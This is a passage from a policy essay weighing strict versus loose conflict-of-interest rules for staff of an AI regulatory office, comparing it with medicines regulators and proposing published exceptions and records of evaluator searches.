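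The argument against strict conflict rules is strong because such rules can themselves weaken an office's independence. If honest staff cannot recognise a misleading result, the office is already subject to information capture, even without bribes, shares or job offers. Medicines regulators can apply strict rules because they can draw on thousands of doctors with no industry ties, while a three-year wait in AI can outlast several generations of models. Britain chose to hire from the leading developers, and its institute was testing new models while the AI Office still had unfilled posts.

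Integrity rules have not caused the AI Office's shortages so far. Candidates faced lower pay, months of waiting and a citizenship requirement. The office had no fixed cooling-off period for recruits from industry, so that could not have deterred them. The British institute's higher pay, faster hiring and looser nationality requirements would attract people even under stricter integrity rules.

The argument also depends on the broadest version of each rule. An engineer who may not judge her former employer's models can still assess other companies' models and teach colleagues how such models work in general. The office mainly loses her judgement on one company. It could still call her as an expert witness, but EMA's procedure would require her former employer to be in the room, and she may hesitate to speak freely. Confidential reports from current employees can supply some of what she leaves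 out.

Lax conflict-of-interest rules can waste expertise too. If an evaluator with shares in one developer helped decide a case against another, the accused company could rely on the Hopveus judgment to ask the EU courts to annul the decision. Months of good technical work by everyone else on the case could then be lost.

The objection still holds in some cases. For example, only three people outside a developer may understand a safety method, and all three may have recently worked there. An AI office could then follow EMA's rule on rapporteurs, which allows an exception when nobody else has comparable expertise. It should also publish the reason for each exception, which EMA's rule does not require, and have a second evaluator without ties work on the same case.

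The office should also record every search for an evaluator with no industry ties and whether it found one, so that it has evidence for any claim that such evaluators are scarce. After two years, it could shorten its cooling-off period if the searches often failed, or refuse further exceptions if they nearly always succeeded.
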